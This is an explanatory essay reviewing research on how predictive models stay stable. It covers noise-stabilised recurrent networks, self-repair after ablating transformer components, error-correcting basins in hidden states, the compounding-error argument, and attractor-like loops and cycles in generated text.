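The constant signal suggests stabilising an unstable loop by corrupting the inputs and keeping the targets clean. Wikner, Harvey and colleagues (2022), in *Stabilizing Machine Learning Prediction of Dynamics*, tested this on a chaotic pattern that moves around a ring of 64 points. They used reservoirs of only 500 nodes, to make stability hard to achieve, and ran each of 1,000 closed-loop predictions for 16,000 steps. The last column of the table gives the median time until the forecast error passed 20%, in units of the time a small error takes to grow about 2.7-fold.

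| Training method | Stable runs out of 1,000 | Accurate forecast time |
|---|---|---|
| Next-step loss alone | 0 | 0.05 |
| Penalty on large output weights | 565 | 0.71 |
| Input noise and a weight penalty | 1,000 | 4.24 |

The noise was only about 0.02% of the signal's standard deviation. Even so, it provided nearly all the stabilisation in the last row, where the weight penalty was some 300 million times weaker than in the row above. Wikner and colleagues chose the strength of the noise and penalties to give as many stable runs as possible, so 1,000 out of 1,000 is a best case. Adding more noise than necessary shortened the time for which forecasts stayed accurate. This drawback doesn't appear with the constant signal, because a predictor can ignore its input there without becoming less accurate.

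Their explanation is that noise pushes the training inputs slightly off the attractor, and the network learns to return to it because the targets are clean. They call this reasoning heuristic, since the noise is added while the network receives the real signal, but the stability they want to explain is that of the closed loop. For the constant signal, a single number determines the behaviour in both settings. A reservoir also has memory, so one error can affect many later steps.

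A "clean target" can be either the next value of the clean signal or the change from its current value. For the constant signal that change is always zero, so a predictor trained to output the change from noisy inputs learns to add nothing, and an error of 0.1 stays at 0.1. *Walking the Score Manifold* (Tauberschmidt, Moser and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in a model of video and physical systems, which isn't a recurrent network. The researchers displace the input sideways from its path and set the target so that only a fraction $e^{-\lambda h}$ of the displacement remains after a time $h$. They choose the rate of return, $\lambda$, rather than learning it from the data.

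A more direct method is to mix the model's own predictions into its training, which is then no longer teacher forcing. *Autoregressive deep learning for real-time simulation of soft tissue dynamics* (2026) describes a model of brain tissue for virtual surgery that drifted when trained by teacher forcing alone. Its closed-loop test loss was 1.90 after that training and 0.35 after the mixed training.

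### Maps, replay and an automatic recovery

Next-step prediction can also give a network's state a structure that isn't directly visible in its inputs. *Predictive learning as a network mechanism for extracting low-dimensional latent space representations* (Recanatesi, Farrell and colleagues, 2021) uses a grid of 25 places, each with its own random set of five cards. A small network received the cards at one place and a move such as "north", and had to predict the cards at the next place. The cards contain no information about the layout, but after training the network's states formed a grid.

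The network has to predict the same cards whether it moves north into a place or is already there and stays put, and in these simulations training gave both situations nearly the same state. This can hold for every place only if a given move, such as north, always shifts the state by about the same amount, which lays the states out as a grid. Without the moves as input, the network still learned a distorted version of the map, because neighbouring places follow one another in the data.

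Recanatesi and colleagues then trained a recurrent network on an agent wandering around a square arena with coloured walls. The network received the agent's moves and the readings of five sensors, and it predicted the next readings. Individual nodes became active in particular parts of the arena. When they trained the same network to reproduce the current readings instead, the nodes did not appear to develop this tuning. The inputs were the same in both cases, so the difference came from training the network to predict.

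A map of this kind would be useful to a system that corrects its position. But from the tuning we can learn only which state corresponds to which place, and the network may depend on its sensors to keep the two matched. If someone pushed the state to the wrong part of the map and cut off the sensors, the state might stay there.

Neuroscientists study something close to this in sleeping and resting animals. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* describes replay as brain activity from waking experience that recurs offline. Cells that fired in sequence as an animal crossed a room fire in the same sequence while it rests, and sometimes they trace routes the animal has never taken. A predictive network that did this would have to move through its map without sensory input, which requires more than place-like tuning. A network that drifted off the map after a few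 steps would have learned where things are, but not the closed-loop dynamics needed to stay on the map.

In *From Prediction to Self*, Ye (2026) trained a recurrent network to predict a signal made of sine waves and noise. The network was a GRU, which has gates that control how much of the old state it keeps. Partway through a run, Ye injected noise into the network's 192-number state, and the state recovered by 95.0% within hundreds of steps. The state had also settled into a simple pattern, with 95% of its variation in 5 of the 192 dimensions. The network passed six of the seven tests that Ye had set in advance.

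These figures sound like learned self-stabilisation, but in this experiment the recurrent weights were random and frozen. Ye trained only the readout, which has no influence on the state. What's more, the 192 numbers are moving averages of the GRU's output $g_t$:

$$h_t = (1 - \alpha)h_{t-1} + \alpha g_t$$

In Ye's equations, $g_t$ depends on the signal and on a separate internal state of the GRU, not on $h$. A disturbance to $h$ is therefore multiplied by $1 - \alpha$ at each step, whatever the network has learned. In the slowest averages $\alpha$ is 0.02, so 13% of the disturbance remains after 100 steps and 2% after 200. The averaging formula is enough to produce the observed recovery. The network also kept receiving the signal throughout, and the reported figures come from one run.

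In a different test, Ye trained the recurrent weights of a network that acted on its own input. An extra loss taught the network to represent whether it was currently acting. After Ye removed that loss, a readout could still identify, with 94.9% accuracy, whether the network was acting, compared with 53.9% in a control where the actions didn't depend on the network's state. Because training included the extra loss, the experiment doesn't test prediction alone.

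### Language models that settle on a prediction

Looped language models are recurrent because they apply the same block of layers several times before predicting each token. *Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) cites an analysis by Blayney and colleagues, which found that for the vast majority of tokens the loop's state converges to a fixed point, a state that further repetitions don't change. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad built a new design, the Attractor Model, around this observation.

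An Attractor Model starts with an ordinary transformer, the backbone, which produces a first proposal $y_0$ for the next token. A smaller network $F$ then refines it. The model's prediction is the state $y^*$ that $F$ leaves unchanged:

$$y^* = F(y^*, y_0)$$

Software searches for $y^*$ by applying $F$ repeatedly and extrapolating from the results until the remaining change is small enough. Training uses the usual next-token loss on the prediction at $y^*$. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad trained base models of 140, 370 and 770 million parameters this way on web text, with no post-training.

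The largest Attractor Model reached a perplexity of 12.09 on held-out text, against 13.08 for an ordinary transformer of the same size. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. A larger transformer, with 1.3 billion parameters and trained on twice as much text, was slightly better on held-out text, at 11.95, and on one of two benchmark collections. The Attractor Model was better on the other collection and on Lambada, a test of predicting a passage's last word from its wider context, where its perplexity was 15.21 against 17.26.

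Much of the stability here comes from the design. The designers define the prediction as a fixed point, supply software to find it, and feed the proposal $y_0$ into every refinement step. In a 60-million-parameter version, the search converged for 99.7% of tokens. When $y_0$ was used only as the starting point, it converged for 12.4%.

Finding a fixed point doesn't prove that it is an attractor, either. With $k = 1.5$, the constant-signal predictor has a fixed point at 1. Software that extrapolates from 1.1 and 1.15 will find it immediately, but plain repetition moves away from it. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad provide better evidence, since they generally found that a refinement step shrank small differences near the fixed point. In that case, plain repetition would return to it after a small push.

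They also argue that training itself keeps the loop stable. The exact gradient contains a factor which, for a single number, is $1/(1-k)$. This factor is 2 at $k = 0.5$, 10 at $k = 0.9$ and 100 at $k = 0.99$, and its growth stops gradient descent from pushing $k$ all the way to 1. It gives no such protection at the other edge of the stable range, $k = -1$, where it is only 0.5. However, the 140- and 370-million-parameter runs used an approximation that takes less compute and omits this factor. The 60-million-parameter version that converged for 99.7% of tokens did too, so its convergence must have another cause.

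As training went on, the backbone's proposals moved closer to the fixed point, until removing the refinement network reduced quality little or not at all. The loop had been useful mainly for training the backbone. An ordinary transformer can evidently learn to produce roughly the prediction that a corrective loop would have reached. Without the loop, though, nothing brings the prediction back if someone disturbs it.

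A stable loop can also settle on a wrong answer. *Equilibrium Reasoners* (2026) trains networks to reach solutions by moving towards attractors, and adds a little noise to each step partly to keep the networks from converging too early on incorrect stable states. The Attractor Model's loop is also limited to refining the prediction for one token at a time. A stray sentence in the text changes $y_0$, which shifts the fixed point.

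### What carries over to ordinary transformers

An ordinary transformer's only recurrent state is the text and the hidden states stored from earlier positions. But its loss, like a reservoir computer's, measures only how well it predicts existing data. Two transformers could therefore predict existing text equally well and behave quite differently after a mistake that existing text never contains.

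Text contains some examples of deviation and recovery. A misprint followed by normal prose is a noisy input with a clean target, and a digression that returns to the subject is a natural deviation with its own rate of return. If the constant-signal result carries over to text, a base model should recover from misprints and digressions roughly as writers do. For errors that only models make, training may leave the equivalent of $k$ unconstrained, and the model's response then depends on how it generalises.

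A disturbance to a reservoir fades because each update shrinks what remains of it. A transformer, however, keeps each stored hidden state unchanged for as long as that position stays in the context. Damage to a stored state therefore persists, and recovery depends on later positions drawing on that state less or computing something that offsets the damage.

A language model also has to choose a whole token at each step, which can keep small errors out of its output. If the constant-signal predictor with $k = 1.5$ had to round its output to a whole number, then starting from 1.1 it would compute 1.15 and round to 1, removing the error. Starting from 3, it would go to 4, then compute 5.5, and the error would keep growing. Similarly, a slight change to a language model's hidden states may not change the chosen token, in which case the change doesn't appear in the text. It can still affect later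 predictions through the stored hidden states.

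## Damaging a language model in mid-computation

Damage done at one layer of a transformer should reach the last layer unchanged unless the layers in between respond to it. Since 2023, researchers have tested this by removing or altering parts of working models and measuring what the remaining layers do. Most used base models, so the recovery they found came from next-token training or the architecture, not from post-training.

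### Direct and total effects

Ablating a component means replacing its output while the model runs. The replacement can be zeros, the component's average output, or its output on an unrelated text. The component is often an attention head, one of several units that work in parallel within an attention layer.

Researchers usually measure the damage in logits, the scores that the final step turns into probabilities. Raising a token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds by about 2.7. Because the hidden state is a sum, each component adds a share to a token's logit, apart from a rescaling at the end. This share is the component's direct effect. Its total effect is how much the logit changes when an experimenter ablates the component and lets every later layer respond.

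Suppose an attention head adds 2 to the logit for "whistle". An experimenter removes the head, and the logit falls by only 1.2 because later layers make up the other 0.8. Researchers call this self-repair.

The 0.8 could come from a later component that subtracts 0.8 whenever the head promotes "whistle" and stops once the head is removed. In that case, the head's net contribution was only 1.2, and removing the head loses all of it. Alternatively, a component that adds nothing in the undamaged model could add 0.8 after the damage, replacing part of the head's contribution. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, call the first case erasure and the second self-repair, but most later work uses "self-repair" for both.

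### How much later layers restore

McGrath and colleagues gave 1,209 factual prompts to a 7-billion-parameter base model from the Chinchilla family, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. When they did this to attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, also lowered it less. When a middle layer was damaged, the two changes together restored about 70% of the drop in the logit.

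Researchers had suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. But the Chinchilla model was trained without dropout and still shows self-repair, so dropout isn't necessary for it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text in several base models, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 7B. For many heads in later layers, the layers that followed made up for only part of the loss, and the amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes they overcompensated, giving the correct token a higher logit than it had before the ablation.

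Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) give the most precise accounting in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*. They used sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model should prefer "Mary" to "John", and measured the gap between the two names' logits. In six Pythia base models, they damaged the heads that retrieve the right name enough to remove about 0.8 logits of direct contribution. They then repeated the experiment while holding the main responding heads at their undamaged outputs. The table shows the results for four of the six models, in logits.

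| Parameters | Direct contribution removed | Actual loss | Actual loss with responders held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

A negative loss means the gap widened. The smallest model ended up almost exactly where it started because of the responding heads, as the last column shows. The 1-billion-parameter model overshot by 0.23, which is still an error by the disturbance test, though smaller than the error it replaced. The largest model lost about two-thirds of the damaged contribution.

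Milder damage also triggers the response. Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten retrieval heads in the smallest model, using a cruder version of the rounding developers do to save memory. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54.

### Rescaling, suppressors and backups

Some of the repair happens when the model divides the hidden state by a measure of its size, just before the final step. Removing a head usually makes the hidden state smaller, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. For example, if the removal lowers a token's logit from 10 to 8 and the rescaling multiplies that by 1.05, the result is 8.4. This reduces the loss from 2 to 1.6 without any change in what later layers do.

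Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that rescaling makes up for 30% of a head's direct effect. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) attribute at most 4.5% of the repair they checked to rescaling. They replaced a signal with its opposite, which may shrink the hidden state less than deletion does. Rescaling magnifies whatever remains, whether right or wrong, so it doesn't count as correction.

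Suppressors are harder to rule out. Ahmad and colleagues asked four post-trained models whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each model that accounted for more than half of the answer. They then gradually reduced these neurons' signal to zero and reversed it. Most of the downstream parts they tested changed linearly with the signal, whereas a backup that switches on only when the signal is lost should stay flat and then rise. Of 81 parts, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those changed in the opposite direction to the signal. The base versions of the models responded in the same way. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is the easing of an opposition that was always there, rather than a reaction to damage.

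A linear response may or may not be corrective. The one-number predictive-coding network responds in strict proportion to its error, and it is self-stabilising. A suppressor can also respond proportionally, but it reduces signal and disturbance alike. If it always cancels 40% of what a head writes, it cancels 40% of the useful signal along with 40% of any disturbance to the head, so the disturbance is as large as before relative to the signal that remains.

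Suppressors also explain much of the difference between small and large models. In the undamaged 410-million-parameter Pythia, they reduce the gap between the names by about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the 12-billion-parameter model, so the small model has much more suppression that can be lifted.

Suppressors and rescaling explain only part of the recovery. When Gupta and colleagues removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL, another base model, the model recovered 0.97 logits. Suppressors accounted for 0.32 of this, rescaling for about 0.14, and all other components together for 0.51. The 0.51 is the best candidate for components actually taking over the removed heads' work, although some of it may come from suppressors that the researchers didn't identify.

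*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that an experimenter can easily miss a backup. In GPT-2 Small, also a base model, eight known backup heads looked unimportant when removed one at a time. When heads were ranked by importance, a backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head only about 60% of the time. This rose to 94% when heads were ranked by how much their importance grew after the three primary heads were removed.

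Rushing and Nanda's tentative explanation is the iterative inference hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the hidden state is an estimate of the answer, and each layer reduces its remaining error. A head that performs a task also adds a signal to the hidden state that the task is done. If that head is removed, the signal is missing, and the next head capable of the task performs it. This would be very close to the fast loop of predictive coding. Rushing and Nanda support the hypothesis with a head in GPT-2 Medium that contributed less when they added its own output to its input. However, the model doesn't seem to compensate at all for the loss of heads that perform some basic tasks, such as attending to the previous token, which is evidence against the hypothesis.

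### Deleting and swapping whole layers

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia base models. The models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining, and models with more layers held up better. Deleting the first layer, however, ruined the predictions. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had already reported that deleting any layer except the first barely raised perplexity.

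This robustness needn't involve any repair. Lad and colleagues suspect that a transformer works partly as an ensemble, with many short paths through the layers contributing to the prediction of the next token. If 30 layers all add evidence for "whistle" and one is removed, the other 29 can still produce that prediction without changing what they do. They also suspect that dropout made GPT-2 more robust than Pythia.

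The damage is easier to see on harder tasks. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) tested three post-trained models and found that removing a single layer could badly hurt mathematics and coding while leaving summaries largely intact. Even if 95% of a model's predictions stay the same, one token in twenty changes, and one wrong digit can spoil a calculation.

The input can be redundant too. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small transformers only on clean number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, then replaced some of the numbers. The models often still continued the sequence correctly. The outcome depended mostly on the hidden states at the corrupted positions in the early layers, but mostly on those at clean positions by the third or fourth layer. The models may simply have worked out the rule from the remaining numbers. With 40%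 of the numbers corrupted, they were right about half the time. Training on corrupted sequences raised that level to 90%, much as noise in training stabilised the recurrent networks.

### Correction in an undamaged model

Ablation can put a model into states that no text would produce, so it may trigger responses that never occur in normal use. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, therefore started with undamaged models. In five of seven model families, a layer's addition to the hidden state tended to point partly against the previous layer's. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite.

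OLMo 7B showed no consistent pattern of this kind after 5% of its base training, but one had begun to appear by 21% and kept strengthening, so next-token training produces the pattern.

When the researchers then doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer often put part of it back.

They also calculated how the next layer in Llama 3.1 8B, a base model, responds to a small push in each direction. They looked at the fifty directions, out of 4,096, in which the previous layer's contribution was strongest. These held only a modest share of the contribution's variance, upwards of 15%. The responses in them clustered around two values, −1 and +0.5. A response of −1 cancels the push, while a response of +0.5 increases it by half. Scaling every direction by the same factor could not produce both responses.

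Cancelling a push meets the disturbance test for those directions, at least over one layer. This is enough to refute the general claim that next-token training can't build corrective responses, though only on the time scale of a single pass. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer produces several readings of a token and the next layer, which can gather more context, removes the wrong ones, but they haven't tested this. The cancellation is missing from GPT-2, which does repair itself, so it can't account for all self-repair.

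### Regions where small changes fade

Other researchers leave every component in place and change the hidden state slightly. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found regions where small changes barely alter the output, but crossing a region's border alters it greatly. The regions emerge during training and become sharper as training continues or models get larger. Larger models can therefore be less affected by small changes to the hidden state, even though they recover less from losing a head in Gupta and colleagues' experiments.

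*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that the regions around hidden states from real text are flatter than those around artificial or random ones, meaning that small changes to the hidden state affect the model's output less. The regions are therefore not just a side effect of the arithmetic.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, looked for a reason. Models probably represent more concepts than a hidden state has dimensions, so the concepts overlap, and the presence of one makes others look faintly present. An error corrector should remove these false signals while preserving real concepts. It should therefore tolerate a push towards a mixture of two concepts, such as wealth and gender, better than a push towards either alone. To test this, they nudged hidden states at layer 2, measured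 the change near the last layer, and fitted an exponent $p$ that equals 2 if the model tolerates mixtures no better than single concepts. They found about 2.3 for concepts and about 2.0 for random directions.

With $p = 2.3$, an even mixture has to be only about 5% larger to have the same effect, so the preference is small. But it appeared in all six models, including the base models Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim accept that the flat regions may have other causes, such as a general tendency to move hidden states back towards the states that text produces.

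In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) found signs of that tendency in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models. They inserted artificial hidden states with the same average and pattern of variation as real ones. Real states grow longer from layer to layer, but the artificial ones shrank at many layers. After more layers they began to grow at the normal rate, which suggests that they had moved to where real states lie. They also found a ridge between pairs of real states where the layers push neighbouring states apart, as if each real state sat in its own basin.

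These basins are the closest thing to attractors that anyone has found inside a single pass. However, the researchers measured how much the layers compress a basin relative to its surroundings, so a small push might spread less there than elsewhere without shrinking. When a state does return, it returns to a natural region, which may not be where it started. A large push can move it into a neighbouring basin. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding one fixed vector to hidden states from English text made the model predict Chinese characters 59% of the time.

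### Whether the whole hidden state returns

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports an apparently near-perfect recovery in seven ordinary models. The experimenters turned the part of the hidden state most closely tied to the prediction almost completely away from its original direction, and by the second-to-last layer it was back within 2 degrees. Recovery was weaker in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token; one was still about 30 degrees off on a varied set of prompts.

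Angles can mislead here because hidden states grow as later layers add to them. Suppose an experimenter rotates a part of the hidden state with length 1 by 90 degrees. If later layers then add 30 units in the original direction, as they would have without the rotation, the angle falls to about 2 degrees. The displacement is still the same size, but it is now small relative to the hidden state.

*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) avoids this problem by also measuring how much of an added vector remains. The amount left in the vector's own direction fell exponentially over later layers, which growth elsewhere can't explain. The disturbance could still have moved into other directions.

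Some disturbances clearly grow. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) followed the most sensitive directions through two small Pythia base models and found that a full pass stretched disturbances moderately, even after allowing for the growth of the hidden state. Training had made individual layers more sensitive, but their most sensitive directions lined up less well with each other, which limited the total stretching. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) found that disturbances of size $10^{-10}$ grew enormously, whatever their direction. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic makes rounding errors larger than $10^{-10}$ on numbers near 1, so some of this growth may come from rounding rather than from the model.

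A model can amplify disturbances to its hidden state in some directions while correcting them in others. If it cancelled every change, it couldn't respond to its input, so it has to preserve meaningful changes, and it will also preserve a disturbance that resembles one.

A model also needs enough remaining layers to correct damage. In *Transformer Dynamics* (2025), researchers moved the hidden state to new positions at different depths. When moved at layer 7, 15 or 23, the state tended to return towards its usual path, but when moved at layer 31, the second-to-last, it often ended up far away. Damage that late affects the choice of the next token almost directly, and the model can then correct it only in the tokens that follow.

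## Letting a language model run on its own output

An error that a transformer's layers don't correct can end up in the text as a token. In free-running generation, the model then has to continue from that token. Some critics argue that such errors must accumulate until every long text goes wrong.

### The compounding-error argument

Yann LeCun (2024), then Meta's chief AI scientist, put the best-known version on a slide for a talk at Harvard. Let $e$ be the probability that a token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is then

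$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

With $e = 0.01$ and $n = 200$, this leaves about 13%. Halving the error rate only doubles the length at which 13% remains. LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He was still calling these models doomed in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions the assumptions that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that they cannot be repaired. In their formal version of the argument, Bachmann and Nagarajan also assume that only one response is correct.

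By the chain rule, the chance that a single text is error-free is exactly the product of each token's chance of being right given that all the earlier ones were, so the calculation doesn't require errors to be independent. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that errors concentrate in a few key tokens, but concentration alone doesn't raise the chance of an error-free text. Suppose 20 tokens out of 200 have a 10% error rate and the rest have none. The average is still 1%, and the chance of an error-free text is $0.9^{20}$, or 12%. The objection works only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. If a text of 2,000 tokens still had only 20 of them, its chance of being error-free would stay at 12%, while LeCun's formula with a 1% error rate gives about two in a billion.

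Differences between texts have a larger effect. If a model makes no errors on half of all questions and has a 2% error rate per token on the other half, its average error rate is again 1%, but 51% of its 200-token answers contain no errors.

Dependence between errors can also raise the error rate. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a model in which each error raises the chance of later ones, so that the error rate at step $t$ is roughly $\bar q(1+c)^{t-1}$. If $\bar q$ is 0.1% and $c$ is 0.01, the rate reaches 0.7% by step 200. The paper offers this as an intuition and doesn't fit the numbers to any language model.

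The assumption about repair is the important one here. Suppose a model writes that 7 × 8 is 54, and then writes "no, 56". If a text may correct itself, very few tokens make a correct ending impossible, so LeCun's $e$ is tiny, and the open question is how often models take the way back. Miranda suggests a model with two states, on track and off track. If the chance of going off track is $e$ per token and the chance of returning is $r$, the share of time on track settles at

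$$\frac{r}{e+r}$$

For $e = 0.01$ and $r = 0.1$ this is 91%, however long the text. Miranda proposes measuring which formula fits real systems but reports no results. A commenter on the forum post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* points out that models reasoning in writing sometimes reach a wrong answer and then revise it, so the probability of error can fall as well as rise.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) predicts another curve, in which a model corrects its errors until the task passes some level of complexity, and then accuracy drops fast. The paper's core assumption held in several tests but failed in at least one, on addition.

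The number of correct answers depends on the task. A multiplication problem has one, but a letter can be written well in thousands of ways. LeCun's slide allows for a set of correct answers. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) goes further and accepts any output within a chosen distance of a reference answer, so a text can contain small errors and still count as correct.

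LeCun's argument has been a poor forecast of how AI systems perform. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark built from long coding sessions, examines models at up to 1,500 agent steps. At a modest 100 tokens per step, that is 150,000 tokens. To have an even chance of avoiding a fatal error over that length, a model would need an error rate per token, $e$, below one in 200,000. Coding agents do finish long jobs, which counts against the forecast, though outside feedback and post-training help them.

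### When errors must grow with length

Robotics researchers have studied the same problem for decades as imitation learning, where a system learns to act by copying recordings of an expert. Next-token training is a special case in which the experts are human writers. Researchers have traditionally worried that one early mistake could put the system in a situation the expert never encountered, and that it would then fail at every later step. If each of $H$ steps is worth one point and the error rate is $\varepsilon$, the expected loss can be as large as about $\varepsilon H^2$. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$, that is up to about 10 points over 100 steps and 40 points over 200.

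Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this estimate is too pessimistic for the loss that language models use. The next-token losses of a text add up to the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole text. Lowering them therefore fits the model's distribution over whole texts, including the ones it would generate by itself. If some candidate model matches the source exactly, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidates and $n$ is the number of training texts, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

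$$D^2 \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $D$ is the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. On any quality scale from 0 to 1, the model's texts score on average at most $D$ below the expert's. With a million candidates, 100,000 texts and $\delta = 0.01$, this gap is at most about 0.02. The length of the texts doesn't appear in the formula. In the experiments, imitators of a simulated walker and an Atari player did no worse over longer runs, and small language-generation tests gave similar but less clear results.

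No real model matches all human writing exactly, though. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied the case where no candidate model matches the source. They constructed examples where the best candidate has a squared distance of at most $\varepsilon^2$, but next-token training yields one whose squared distance is of the order of $\varepsilon^2 H$, up to the maximum possible distance. They also proved that such examples exist for every training objective that sums a loss over tokens. A different method could avoid this growth with $H$ in principle, but it is impractical. For one simple class of models, they showed that no efficient algorithm can avoid the growth, under a standard cryptographic assumption.

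So errors can grow with length, but they don't have to. Both results concern how far a model strays, and a model can do well by rarely making mistakes. To test whether it recovers from a mistake, researchers have to insert one.

### Shuffling the text and letting the model continue

In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) ran a 16-layer transformer on its own output after training it on Wikipedia using only teacher forcing. "Exposure bias" is the supposed harm from seeing only correct text in training. If it is serious, the model should write much better after an opening by a human than after one of its own.

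The model wrote about 1% better when continuing human-written text than when continuing its own. The gap was no larger after 60 tokens than after 20, and variants with openings of up to 100 tokens gave similar results. Human raters, who scored quality from 0 to 5, gave 3.61 to continuations of 60 human-written tokens and 3.59 to continuations of 60 model-written tokens. They saw a somewhat larger gap, around 3%, in how well the continuation fitted the opening, but this didn't clearly grow with length either.

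Next, the researchers shuffled the words of the opening, which lowered quality by 6% for a 20-token opening and 10% for a 60-token one. The longer the model wrote before they measured quality, the smaller the drop became. This is close to Ashby's test across generated tokens, and a base model passes it. The model's training text also predates the reasoning traces that complicate results from newer base models.

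The model mainly recovered its grammar. In one example, the researchers gave it 120 shuffled tokens from an article about Frank Headlam, an air force officer. It continued with a wing commander who replaced Headlam in 1942, a subject it could pick up from the shuffled words. After 120 tokens of random words, it wrote recognisable English about New Canterbury City and the vice president of a political party. The random words had no subject, so the example can't show whether the model would recover one it had lost.

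He and colleagues point out that a model that ignores all context would easily pass their test. Shuffled words also get further back in the text as the model writes, so some of the recovery may be forgetting. They checked this partly by comparing a small model's next-word probabilities with those of a larger model that had generated the small model's training text, and saw the same recovery.

### Loops, cycles and favourite subjects

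Many models start repeating themselves if they run on their own output for long enough. If the software always picks the most probable token, a model may write the same sentence until someone stops it. Repetition makes further repetition more likely, so a phrase that has already appeared three times is quite likely to appear a fourth time. Inserting a stray word after twenty copies would probably not end the loop, which makes it stable by Ashby's test even though the text is useless.

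Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, examined such loops with the methods used for recurrent networks. To make the output continuous, Jones fed the model the average of all its tokens' input vectors, weighted by the probability it gave each token, instead of the vector of one chosen token. The prompt stayed fixed and each new average replaced the last, so the same rule applied at every step. In fifteen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, this loop either settled into repeating text or behaved chaotically, depending on the temperature (how evenly the software spreads probability over tokens) and on steering.

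The loop's derivative explains much of this. It is the product of three factors: one over the temperature, the spread of the competing tokens' vectors, and the network's own sensitivity. Take just two tokens, with vectors 0 and 1 and probabilities $1-p$ and $p$. The spread is $p(1-p)$, so at temperature 1 and with a sensitivity of 8, each step multiplies a small error by

$$8\,p(1-p)$$

The error doubles at $p = 0.5$ but shrinks to 0.08 times its size at $p = 0.99$. Confident predictions therefore stabilise the loop, while predictions that give the top tokens similar probabilities destabilise it.

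For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, Jones proved by computer that some repeating loops attract nearby states and so are attractors in the strict sense. About 30% of the settings scanned for this model produced chaos. Changing how the software grouped its calculations altered the text of 173 out of 192 chaotic loops, but only 7 out of 192 periodic ones. The detailed results come from a post-trained model, and ordinary generation is a different system because its context keeps growing.

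Longer cycles appear when a model repeatedly rewrites its own text. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models to paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. The versions soon began to alternate. In one case, "safeguard" became "protection" and then "safeguard" again. The table gives the average similarity between each English version and the one two rounds earlier, where 1 means identical.

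| Model | Similarity to the version two rounds earlier |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.71 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.86 |

The cycle persisted when the researchers switched prompts or even models between rounds. The task must be part of the reason, because if B is the most natural rewording of A, then A is often the most natural rewording of B. Translating back and forth produced the same pattern. The procedure also kept the most probable of ten candidates each time, which makes settling into a cycle more likely. All the models were post-trained.

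Conversations between models drift towards recurring subjects and styles. Anthropic reported in 2025 that more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols with hardly any words. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) examined 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics for similar tendencies. Debates between copies of the same model ended up in a region typical of that model, even when the researchers dropped the assigned sides or repeated selected debates with different random seeds. When two different models debated, they influenced each other unequally. Claude Haiku drew its partners towards its own habits, such as commenting on the discussion itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

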